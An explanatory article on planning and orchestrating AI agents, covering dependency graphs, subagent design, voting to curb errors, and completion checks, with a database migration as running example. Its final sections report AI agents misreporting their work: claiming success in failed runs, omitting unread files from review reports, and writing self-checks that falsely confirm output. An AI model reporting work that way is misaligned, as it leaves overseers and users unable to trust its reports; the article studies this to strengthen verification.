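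Zambrano and colleagues conclude that fixed plans are more consistent. Most of their results support this, but it doesn't mean that fixed plans succeed more often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent that replanned solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once in five runs, and on those tasks it succeeded in 39% of runs. The agent with a fixed list of steps solved only 5.7% at least once, but succeeded in 53% of runs on those tasks. Multiplying the two figures gives overall success rates of 3.7% for replanning and 3.0% for the fixed list. When the planner wrote the fixed plan as a short narrative, the overall rate was about 5.5%, so the wording of the plan may matter as much as how often the agent revises it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of replanning, because the replanning agent planned and acted in one model call while the others separated the two jobs. The models were also small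 or old by current standards.

For the migration, a sensible compromise is to plan the main stages in advance, since exporting has to come before loading, and to work out the details of each stage when the agent reaches it.

### Dependency graphs and the critical path

Unlike a numbered list, a dependency graph shows which subtasks have to wait for others. *GAP* (2025) defines it as a set of subtasks with an arrow from one to another whenever the second needs the first one's output. If no chain of arrows connects two subtasks, they can run at the same time. The arrows must not form a loop, or every subtask in it would wait for another. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) describes a simple way to prevent loops, in which the model numbers its subtasks and lets each one depend only on subtasks with lower numbers.

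Suppose the migration has these steps and running times:

| Step | Hours | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Export the records | 2 | Nothing |
| Create the new tables | 1 | Nothing |
| Write the comparison script | 3 | Nothing |
| Convert the date formats | 1 | Export |
| Load the records | 4 | Conversion, new tables |
| Compare the totals | 1 | Load, comparison script |
| Point the invoicing program at the new database | 1 | Comparison |

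One agent working through the list takes 13 hours. With enough subagents, the time depends on the critical path, which is the chain of dependent steps with the longest total running time. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) gives the formula

$$L_{\text{total}} = \max_{\text{path}} \sum_{\text{step in path}} L_{\text{step}},$$

where *L* is running time. Here the critical path is export, convert, load, compare and switch over, which takes 2 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9 hours. The chain that begins with the new tables takes 7 hours, and the one that begins with the comparison script takes 5.

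Adding subagents can't bring the job below 9 hours unless one of them shortens a step on the critical path. Writing the script in one hour instead of three saves nothing, because the script isn't needed until the load ends at hour 7. Cutting the load from four hours to two saves two hours. The calculation leaves out the time subagents spend waiting for instructions or reading each other's results, so the real saving would be smaller.

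The multi-agent coding system in *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) uses the graph of dependencies among pieces of code to determine which agent writes each piece and when. Project managers have long used critical paths, which are also based on dependencies between tasks, to schedule work.

The harness can also enforce a graph. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) points out that in the basic agent loop, the model has to keep track of which steps depend on others, and nothing prevents it from running them in the wrong order. It can also rewrite its plan partway through, which makes it hard to work out afterwards which plan an action belonged to. If the harness stores the graph, it can prevent the invoicing program from being switched over until the comparison has finished. But it enforces only the dependencies in the graph. If the model leaves out the comparison's dependence on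 the load, the harness will compare the old totals with an empty database.

### Specifying a subagent's work

A subagent doesn't automatically know what the orchestrator knows. It may not have heard about the duplicate customers, for example, or about the owner's wish to keep the old database. In AOrchestra, the system whose success-minus-cost formula appeared earlier, Ruan and colleagues have the orchestrator create each subagent from four parts:

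| Part | For the subagent that loads the records |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Load every invoice in the converted file, then report the number loaded and list any rejected rows |
| Context | The file's location, the layout of the new tables, and a warning that the old system stored some customers twice |
| Tools | Write access to the new database and no access to the old one |
| Model | A cheap one, since the work is routine |

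The subagent works only with what these parts provide. It then returns a summary, any files it produced and any error messages, and the orchestrator decides what to delegate next. Limiting the subagent's tools can enforce a constraint more reliably than the instruction can, because a subagent without access to the old database can't damage it.

Ruan and colleagues tested the value of the context on 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files. The system answered 96% correctly when the orchestrator selected the context for subagents, 86% when subagents received only an instruction, and 84% when they received the orchestrator's entire history. The gap between 96% and 84% is only six tasks, but the results suggest that passing on the entire history can be as bad as passing on no context.

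On the full GAIA set, AOrchestra with Gemini 3 Flash scored 80%, compared with 66% for the best of the other systems using that model. It scored 53% against 34% on command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench, and 82% against 64% on software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 in the subagents, it scored 76% on the software repairs, while a simple coding agent using the same model scored 84%.

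AOrchestra also cost $0.79 per GAIA task, compared with $0.07 for ReAct with the same model. Changing the fourth part, the subagents' model, to DeepSeek-V3.2 cut the cost to $0.14 and the score to 68%.

### Waiting for earlier findings

AOrchestra's orchestrator chooses subtasks one after another without keeping an explicit graph of their dependencies. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a graph and brings back the hierarchical task network, with a language model writing the methods during the job. Its planner stores two kinds of link. Hierarchy links connect a task to its subtasks, and dependency links connect subtasks of the same parent when one needs another's result. A task is ready when it has no subtasks of its own, hasn't started, and has no unfinished prerequisites. The planner waits until a task is ready before deciding whether to split it further or hand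 it to an orchestrator, which directs its own group of subagents. When all of a task's subtasks have finished, the planner combines their results and passes them up to the parent.

Waiting to split a later task helps because an earlier result often determines how to split it. Suppose the plan contains "find the duplicate customers" followed by "merge the duplicate customers". If the search finds fourteen pairs and two of them show different balances, the planner can split the second task into merging the other twelve pairs and asking the owner about those two. If it split the second task before the search, it would have to guess which subtasks were needed.

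One of the researchers' test questions involved an author of a 1993 role-playing-game supplement who later wrote a children's book. The planner waited until a subagent had found the supplement's four authors, then created a task to check those four. A version that planned everything in advance searched separately for children's authors with role-playing credits and then had to reconcile the two lists. Both versions reached the right answer, but the one that waited needed four research tasks instead of five.

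Deng and colleagues compared HTN-Orchestrate with ReAct and two other agent systems, all using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Better of the other two systems | HTN-Orchestrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 73.9% | 87.3% | 89.7% |
| FrontierScience-Research (open-ended research problems) | 25.0% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad (olympiad science problems) | 74.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
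| SUPERChem (chemistry reasoning) | 65.2% | 68.8% | 73.4% |
| PRL-Bench (physics research tasks) | 36.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |

It came first on all five, but these scores reflect the whole system, which includes teams of subagents and a way to rebuild a failed plan. To isolate the effect of waiting, Deng and colleagues ran 200 BrowseComp questions with and without it. Accuracy was 92.0% with waiting and 90.5% when the planner split everything in advance, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. The planner waited for a result before splitting a task on only 57 of the 200 questions, so a large effect was unlikely. The median time per question was also lower with waiting, at 25.2 minutes compared with 30.0, so the clearest benefit may be less wasted work.

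The system counts a prerequisite as completed even if the subagents couldn't resolve it, so that later research can use partial findings. This rule would be dangerous in the migration, because the task of switching the invoicing program over would become ready even if the comparison of totals ended without a clear answer. A controller that changes real records should require the comparison to succeed, not just finish.

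### How errors compound over many steps

Small failure rates already compound in a five-stage migration, and the problem gets much worse with more steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, the probability falls to about 0.004%. For a 100-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.99% of the time.

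*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reached this level of reliability with a system called MAKER, which cuts the job into the smallest possible steps and gives each one to several separate model calls. The harness collects answers until one leads every other by *k* votes, then uses that answer and moves on to the next step.

Take a lead of *k* = 2 and a step on which each answer is right 99% of the time. The first two answers are both right with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and the step is done. They are both wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and if they agree, the wrong answer wins. Otherwise the vote is level and the race starts again. The right answer therefore wins with probability 0.9801 / (0.9801 + 0.0001), or about 99.99%. In general, if each answer is right with probability *p*, the right one wins with probability

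$$p_{\text{step}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

This formula pessimistically assumes that all wrong answers are identical. With *k* = 2, the 100-step job succeeds about 99% of the time instead of 37%. It takes about 204 model calls instead of 100, because most steps need only two answers.

The required lead grows slowly with the number of steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a million steps need a lead of four for a 99% chance that all of them are right, so the number of calls per step only about doubles again. Giving each agent more steps at a time is much more expensive, because two attempts at a long piece of work seldom match exactly. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each agent 100 such steps instead of one multiplies the expected cost by about 2.7 for the same lead, and giving it 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

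The researchers tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, received the strategy, the current positions and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting positions. When an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, the system made every move correctly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models could follow a known procedure for that many steps.

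### When voting works

MAKER needs steps that somebody can specify in advance. In the Hanoi run, people supplied the strategy and decided that one move was one step. Each call could start from a short description of the current position, and the harness could immediately check whether two answers matched. Converting the date on one invoice has these properties, but working out why the totals disagree doesn't, because nobody knows beforehand how many steps it will take, and two good explanations may share few words. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from letting models vote on the decomposition itself, but only for multiplying large numbers.

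The arithmetic also assumes that the calls don't share errors. In a preliminary test, two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common. In the full run of a million steps, independent errors would have made the first two answers both wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened on many more when the harness accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Excessive length and bad formatting tended to mean that the model had become confused, so the final system discarded such answers and asked again. Even then, one step took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

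If a model gets a particular step wrong more often than right, voting makes an error more likely. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time. If voting stops when one answer leads by two votes, the right answer wins with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. One such step in a chain of 100 limits the whole job to about a 16% chance of success, even if the other 99 steps never fail.

Using different models helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than the one time in three expected by chance, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

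*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a legal test, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. But at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, and the vote often missed that answer.

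These questions tested knowledge, where models can share a misconception, while MAKER's errors were mostly occasional slips in a procedure the model could follow. The migration could involve both kinds of error. If a model miscopies one invoice in a thousand, a vote will almost certainly catch the mistake. But if the old system wrote dates as 03/04/2025, ten copies of the model may all read this as March 4 when the firm meant April 3. The agent would do better to search the file for a date such as 25/04/2025, where the first number must be the day.

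## When does splitting the work help, and when does it hurt?

A dependency graph shows which parts of a job can run at the same time, but not whether several agents would do them better than one. Each extra agent uses tokens and knows only what the others pass on, so a team has to gain enough elsewhere to make up for both.

### A task that suits a team

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, gives parts of it to subagents working in parallel, and combines their results. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched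 step by step and failed.

That question is close to ideal for a team. Agents can look up each company's board independently, the web pages could easily overfill one context window, and combining the results only means joining lists.

However, the two systems didn't use the same number of tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens. Anthropic largely agrees, and describes teams as a way to use more tokens on a task than one agent can.

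Whether that is worthwhile depends on λ, the weight on cost. If one agent can do a piece of work for $10, a team might cost $37.50. If λ is 0.002 per dollar, as before, the team has to raise the chance of success by at least 5.5 percentage points to justify the extra $27.50.

Early versions of the lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query, so Anthropic wrote rules into the prompt. Under these rules, finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities. The lead agent still has to recognise which kind of query it has.

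The lead agent also has to explain clearly how the work is divided. When it told subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs, using the same tools and prompts. In the independent design, several agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without checking them. In the centralized design, an orchestrator directs the others and checks their work. In the decentralized design, the agents debate as equals. The hybrid design is the centralized one with some discussion between subagents. The researchers tested up to nine models on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations.

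| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The largest gain, a relative improvement of 80.8%, came in financial analysis, where one subagent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The largest losses came on PlanCraft, where every multi-agent design did worse than a single agent and the independent one fell to 17.0%. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one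 agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and all three could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but their figures don't quite fit that description. The centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns against 7.2 for a single agent, and achieved about a third as many successes per token. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra computation. The losses on PlanCraft look even worse, since the teams did more work than the single agent.

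The design also affected how errors spread. The researchers estimated from the execution records that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked the work. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how much more often teams failed. Across all six benchmarks, independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%. The orchestrator's checking still seems useful, because it made agents less likely to contradict themselves or forget what they had already established.

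The voting described earlier is an alternative to debate that uses less compute. *PACE* (2026) reviews several comparisons at equal budgets. In one, sampling a model repeatedly and taking the most common answer matched or beat debate in 93% of settings.

### Long contexts and lossy handoffs

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) attribute these mixed results to two problems. The first, the attention tax, is that a single agent's context grows at every step, and models tend to make more mistakes as it grows. A fresh agent avoids this but starts from a summary that may leave out something important, which is the handoff tax.

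Suppose a step fails with probability ε when the context holds *c* tokens. The researchers define the step's loss as

$$g(c) = -\ln\big(1-\varepsilon(c)\big).$$

Losses are convenient because they add up. If the losses over a whole job sum to *G*, the job succeeds with probability *e*<sup>−*G*</sup>. In a team, each handoff adds a further loss *h*.

Their example is an agent reconciling a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and *g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*. The first step then fails about 1% of the time, the 22nd about 5% and the 100th about 19%. One agent would complete 20 transactions without an error 57% of the time.

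If four agents handle five transactions each, with a 300-token summary at each handoff and roughly a 2% chance that the handoff loses something essential (*h* = 0.02), the success rate rises to 71%. With 100 transactions, the team succeeds 16% of the time and the single agent almost never does. But on the 20-transaction job, the single agent would do better if each handoff had more than about a 9% chance of losing something essential.

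Anchan and Sen then tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how one agent's accuracy declined and how much a handoff hurt performance, and predicted that splitting the work would start to beat using a single agent at 10 steps. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the team's success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't run shorter jobs, so the test doesn't show that a single agent does better below 10 steps. It also used only one task and one AI model.

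The model also helps explain a mathematical argument against teams, which is correct but assumes there is no attention tax. A summary can't contain more information than the history it came from, so a team working from summaries can't beat a single agent that makes perfect use of the same history.

How much a handoff loses depends on where the work is split. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw a trajectory as a graph in *When to Use Subagents*, with arrows showing which steps depend on which. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal would disconnect the graph into two parts. Splitting the work there is relatively safe because only one result has to be passed on. If dozens of arrows cross the split, the summary has to cover all of those dependencies.

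Their system, SAIGE, creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge. They compared it with a single agent and three general multi-agent methods, all using GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Three general methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole code repository) | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
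| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

The general methods did worse than the single agent on both programming benchmarks, where later steps tend to depend on many earlier ones. They mostly did better on research and everyday tasks. SAIGE avoided most of the loss in programming but didn't beat the single agent. Results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro were similar, except that SAIGE did slightly better than the single agent on NL2Repo.

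### How finely to split

Most comparisons of teams change several things at once. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, changed only how many workers shared the job. The workers had to determine the value added tax on 40 invented sales, some across borders, in five steps: classify the goods or services, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the seller or the customer owes the tax. Ordinary code acted as the orchestrator, and every worker ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate test, Santos replaced one step's result with a wrong one in the correct format.

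| Workers | Correct | Tokens per case | Correct with a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 11,300 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 83.0% | 14,600 | 34.5% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 13,600 | 34.5% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 15,800 | 31.0% |

A single agent without an orchestrator scored 75.5%. With a longer prompt that brought its token use closer to that of two workers, it scored 76.5%. The middle of the range looks best, but with only 40 cases, none of Santos's four planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

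Splitting the job more finely moved the errors from the early steps to the last one. With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong answers first went wrong at choosing the country; with two workers, none did. With five, 39 of the 46 wrong answers first went wrong at the last step, where a worker had to combine four results it hadn't produced.

The planted error did more damage when several workers shared the job, because later workers treated the earlier result as fact. The format checks couldn't catch the error. Better individual workers won't necessarily prevent errors from compounding in this way.

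One result suggests an alternative to splitting the work. When Santos forced the single worker's first attempt to time out, so that it had to start again, accuracy rose to 88%, but the run used about 2.9 times as many tokens as usual. Santos suggests that the checks were selecting the best of several complete attempts. Although the finding was unplanned, it is a reason to compare a team with a single agent given more tries.

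There is probably no single best number of agents for every job. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five in the centralized design. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as agents were added. These token counts don't measure the quality of the work.

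### Can a team of small models replace a large one?

A team could also save money by using cheaper models. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of small models with one large model from the same Qwen3 family. The team had an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and three subagents of the same size, for searching the web, running code and reading files. The large model had 32 billion parameters and used the tools itself. Both the orchestrator and the large model reasoned in writing before acting.

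The small team and the large model both scored 23.0% on GAIA, whose questions need web searches and files. The small team scored higher on AIME competition mathematics, 55.0% to 45.0%, and 1 to 2.5 points lower on the other three benchmarks. It was also about four times as fast, averaging 8.5 seconds per question against the large model's 34.3.

The orchestrator stopped calling its subagents on the mathematics problems, so dividing the work had little to do with the team's win there. Unlike the large model, the orchestrator had a structured memory that summarised its progress. Without that memory, the team's AIME score fell from 55.0% to 36.7%. The subagents mattered on GAIA, but a single 8-billion-parameter model using the tools directly still scored 21.8%, only two questions behind the team.

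Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator matters much more than the subagents. When the orchestrator used written reasoning, replacing the 8-billion-parameter subagents with 1.7-billion-parameter ones made no difference on GAIA. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on BrowseComp-Plus, where a weak orchestrator with strong subagents beat a strong orchestrator with weak subagents in all three model families, by only two to five points.

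The difference may come from how much work each subagent does. The subagents in Żywot and colleagues' study each answered one short request, while those in Kim and colleagues' study worked through several steps and had more chances to go wrong. AOrchestra also did worse on GAIA when its subagents used a cheaper model. A small model is therefore a reasonable choice for a subagent that converts dates, but riskier for one that has to find out why a customer's total is wrong.

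### Do stronger models still benefit?

A team can improve little on a single agent that already succeeds most of the time. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt when a single agent's success rate was above about 45%. They later tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% with the best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

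The 45% figure is only a rough guide. The effect behind it was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105) once the researchers accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Terminal-Bench was below the 45% threshold, yet the centralized teams still lost. The researchers' full formula picked the best design for 87% of the held-out combinations in the original data, but for all three newer models it picked the hybrid design, which was never the best.

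Other studies also suggest that the advantage can shrink. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), a team did slightly better than a single agent with models that don't reason before answering. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, the single agent scored 0.932 and the team 0.904. The team still cost less, because the single agent's prompt had to contain the instructions for every role. In Yuan and colleagues' everyday tasks, the best general method led the single agent by 12.3 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but by 4.9 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored higher as a single agent.

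Splitting the work still helps, at least for searching. Deng and colleagues' HTN-Orchestrate clearly beat a basic agent on BrowseComp with a late-2026 model, although the comparison didn't limit both to the same budget. Better models may also be better at orchestrating a team, which would raise the team's score as well as the single agent's.

### Two parts of the migration

Suppose the final comparison finds 120 customers whose totals don't match, and each customer's history takes up 5,000 tokens. The histories total 600,000 tokens, so a single agent would either exceed its context window or work with a very long context. Twelve subagents could take ten customers each and return one line per customer, giving the cause and amount of the mismatch. A script could then join the lines into a table. It makes sense to keep this last step simple because combining results was the weakest skill the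 benchmark SwarmBench measured.

The orchestrator should still have one agent look at a few customers first. If most of the mismatches come from the same misread date format, twelve subagents would each have to discover it separately. Once the first agent has found the common cause, the orchestrator can fix it and divide only the remaining customers among subagents.

Repairing the failed load is a poor task to split. After the agent merges some duplicate customers and runs the load again, the database rejects invoices that refer to the customer numbers the agent removed. The right repair depends on which number the agent kept for each customer, and the next error may depend on that repair. If separate subagents handled the duplicates, the invoices and the dates, they would edit the same conversion script based on different assumptions. One agent should make the repairs until the load succeeds.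 A fresh agent can then compare the totals, because it needs only the finished database and a short list of the merged customers.

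## How does a controller know that the work is finished?

Comparing the totals at the end of the migration only helps if the controller runs the comparison and acts on the result. The controller can declare success while invoices are still missing, or it can keep working on a database that was already correct on Thursday. Declaring success too early is usually worse for the firm, which may not discover the missing invoices until a customer disputes a bill. Never stopping wastes money, and an agent that keeps editing finished records may also damage them.

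### Why models misjudge their own progress

In the basic agent loop, the run ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, so both errors involve the same signal. Many agent frameworks rely on a similar signal. The alternative is a coded test, but *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) points out that developers have to write a separate one for each task.

Researchers measured how accurately models report their progress in simulated telecom support. The agent had to end each message to the customer with a tag showing whether it had changed nothing yet, had made changes but not finished, or had finished. To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation and read the state of the simulated system.

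GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct tag for the stage of the task at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but less than 12% of the time in between. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, most wrong tags described an earlier stage, and 10% to 18% marked the task as complete. In one run, the model ended the job with a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required 200.

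Some newer models make the opposite error. Once the researchers removed some extra formatting, GPT-6 Astra's tags were correct throughout the middle of the task. After the task was complete, 48% were correct, and every wrong tag described the work as unfinished. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. This may partly be sensible caution, since these models rarely reported completion before the customer indicated that the problem was solved.

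A model has to infer whether the work is finished from the request, its own plan and the tool results in its context. A plan followed by a series of successful commands looks much like a finished job, even if nobody has checked the outcome. But a cautious model may have no clear stopping point, because one more check can always seem worthwhile.

Three studies measured how often agents claim success in runs that failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service agents and coding agents that operated personal apps. *RUIBench* (2026) and *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that controlled robots.

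| Task | Failed runs in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|
| Airline support | 45% |
| Retail support | 47% |
| Telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result | 3% |
| Coding agents using personal apps | 76% |
| Robot control in RUIBench, using Codex | 71% |
| Robot control in RUIBench, using Claude Code | 82% |
| Robot control in CodeActionBench, three agents | 15–34% |

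The rows aren't directly comparable. The personal-app figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and covers only runs in which the agent reported a result. An independent check may discourage false claims, which would help explain the low telecom figure, but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

The robot agents in *RUIBench* often claimed success without looking again. Claude Code made 70% of its false claims this way, and Codex made 92%. When failed actions were reported to the agent, it still claimed success in 81.2% of failed runs, down from 87.5%. A task can fail even when every action succeeds, just as an exported file can lack some of the invoices even when every load command runs without an error.

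### Four completion criteria

A controller can base its decision on a check run by code, a checklist fixed before the work starts, a separate model's judgement or the agent's own statement. They run roughly from strongest to weakest, but the migration could satisfy any of them with records missing:

| Criterion | How it could be satisfied while records are missing |
|---|---|
| Check run by code | The script compares the new database with Tuesday's export, so it never looks for the 31 invoices added since |
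| Checklist fixed in advance | The agent ticks "load the records", but the database rejected 40 invoices and no item covers rejected rows |
| Separate judging model | The judge reads a log that ends in "load complete" and never queries either database |
| Agent's own statement | The agent remembers starting the load and reports that every invoice has moved |

A coded check is strong because its result doesn't depend on how confident the agent is. But if the agent writes the check, it can make the same mistake in both the check and the work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes this problem in Terminal-Bench 4, where agents can't see the tests that will grade them and have to write their own. In one hardware-design task, an agent found a difference between its design's output and its own reference model. It left the design unfixed, compared two different video frames, found no difference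 between them, and took this as proof that the output was exact.

The firm can reduce this risk by defining the check before the migration starts. The script should take every invoice number from the live old database, look it up in the new one, and list any that are missing. It should also compare the amounts, since an invoice can arrive with the wrong total.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) separates an agent's proposal to stop from permission to do so. The agent submits a certificate that links its claims to recorded evidence, and ordinary code checks the certificate against the task's requirements. The migration agent would have to support its claim that "every invoice has moved" with a comparison made after the last load. The code can enforce only the requirements that somebody wrote down.

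A checklist prevents the agent from quietly redefining success halfway through, but someone has to verify that each ticked item is done. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to recheck a feature item by item. The agent reported that all ten tasks were complete and that the feature worked. The developer then tried it and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

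A separate judge can be misled by the same evidence as the agent, even though it isn't committed to the work. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones in customer-service transcripts. They were scored by AUROC, roughly the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, although it had been trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark.

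Judges did better in *RUIBench*, where a fresh model that saw only the final camera images recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The images showed the result, whereas Advani's judges had to infer it from a transcript. Removing the agent's words from the transcript didn't solve the problem, so a judge probably needs access to the final state.

Even then, the judge can miss errors if it checks too little. Suppose the old database contains 12,000 invoices and 40 failed to load. A judge that looks up 50 of the old invoices at random has about an 85% chance of missing all 40 failures, whereas a script can check all 12,000 invoices.

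The agent's own statement that it has finished is the weakest evidence of the four. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviews that required them to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

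### Failed endings in multi-agent systems

Teams add another difficulty, because several agents have to agree on when the work is finished. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts read execution traces and developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure types. The experts' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

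The researchers then used OpenAI's o1 model to label 1,642 traces. Its agreement with the experts was somewhat lower, at 0.77. Four of the failure types concern the end of the work:

| Failure type | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| Agents don't recognise the conditions for ending | 12.4% |
| Agents end before meeting the objective | 6.2% |
| Agents don't check the result, or check only part of it | 8.2% |
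| Agents check the result incorrectly | 9.1% |

Together they account for 36% of the labelled failures. Missing the point at which to stop was twice as common as stopping too early, but the comparison is less clear because MAST classifies some early stops as checking failures, such as when a team accepts a bad result after a weak check.

These shares describe models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so current systems may fail in different proportions. But when *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to failed runs of agents that could consult a stronger model, incorrect verification was still one of the two dominant errors, alongside ignoring another agent's input.

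### Loops that no limit covers

If the model never signals completion, something else has to end the run. Most frameworks let developers cap the number of turns, but developers can leave the cap out or put it in the wrong place. For example, the migration's harness might allow five attempts at each load, then restart the whole load whenever the totals disagree. Each restart resets the counter to zero, so the limit never stops the outer loop.

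Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this an infinite agentic loop. Their tool, IAL-Scan, looks for such loops in a project's code without running it:

1. It translates the code into a common description of loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits, because each framework expresses these differently.
2. It connects them in a graph and finds the cycles, which are paths that can lead back to their own starting point.
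3. It keeps cycles that the agent can reach and that repeat a costly action, such as a model call, or keep adding to stored data.
4. It checks whether an effective limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, and neither does a limit on only an inner part of the cycle.

The scan of 6,549 Python projects produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, across 47 projects. In one case, when the model behind an NVIDIA virtual assistant returned an empty reply, the code added a message asking for "a real output" and called the model again, with no maximum number of retries. Unlimited retries like this were the most common pattern (17 cases), followed by unlimited tool calls (16) and agent conversations without a turn limit (14).

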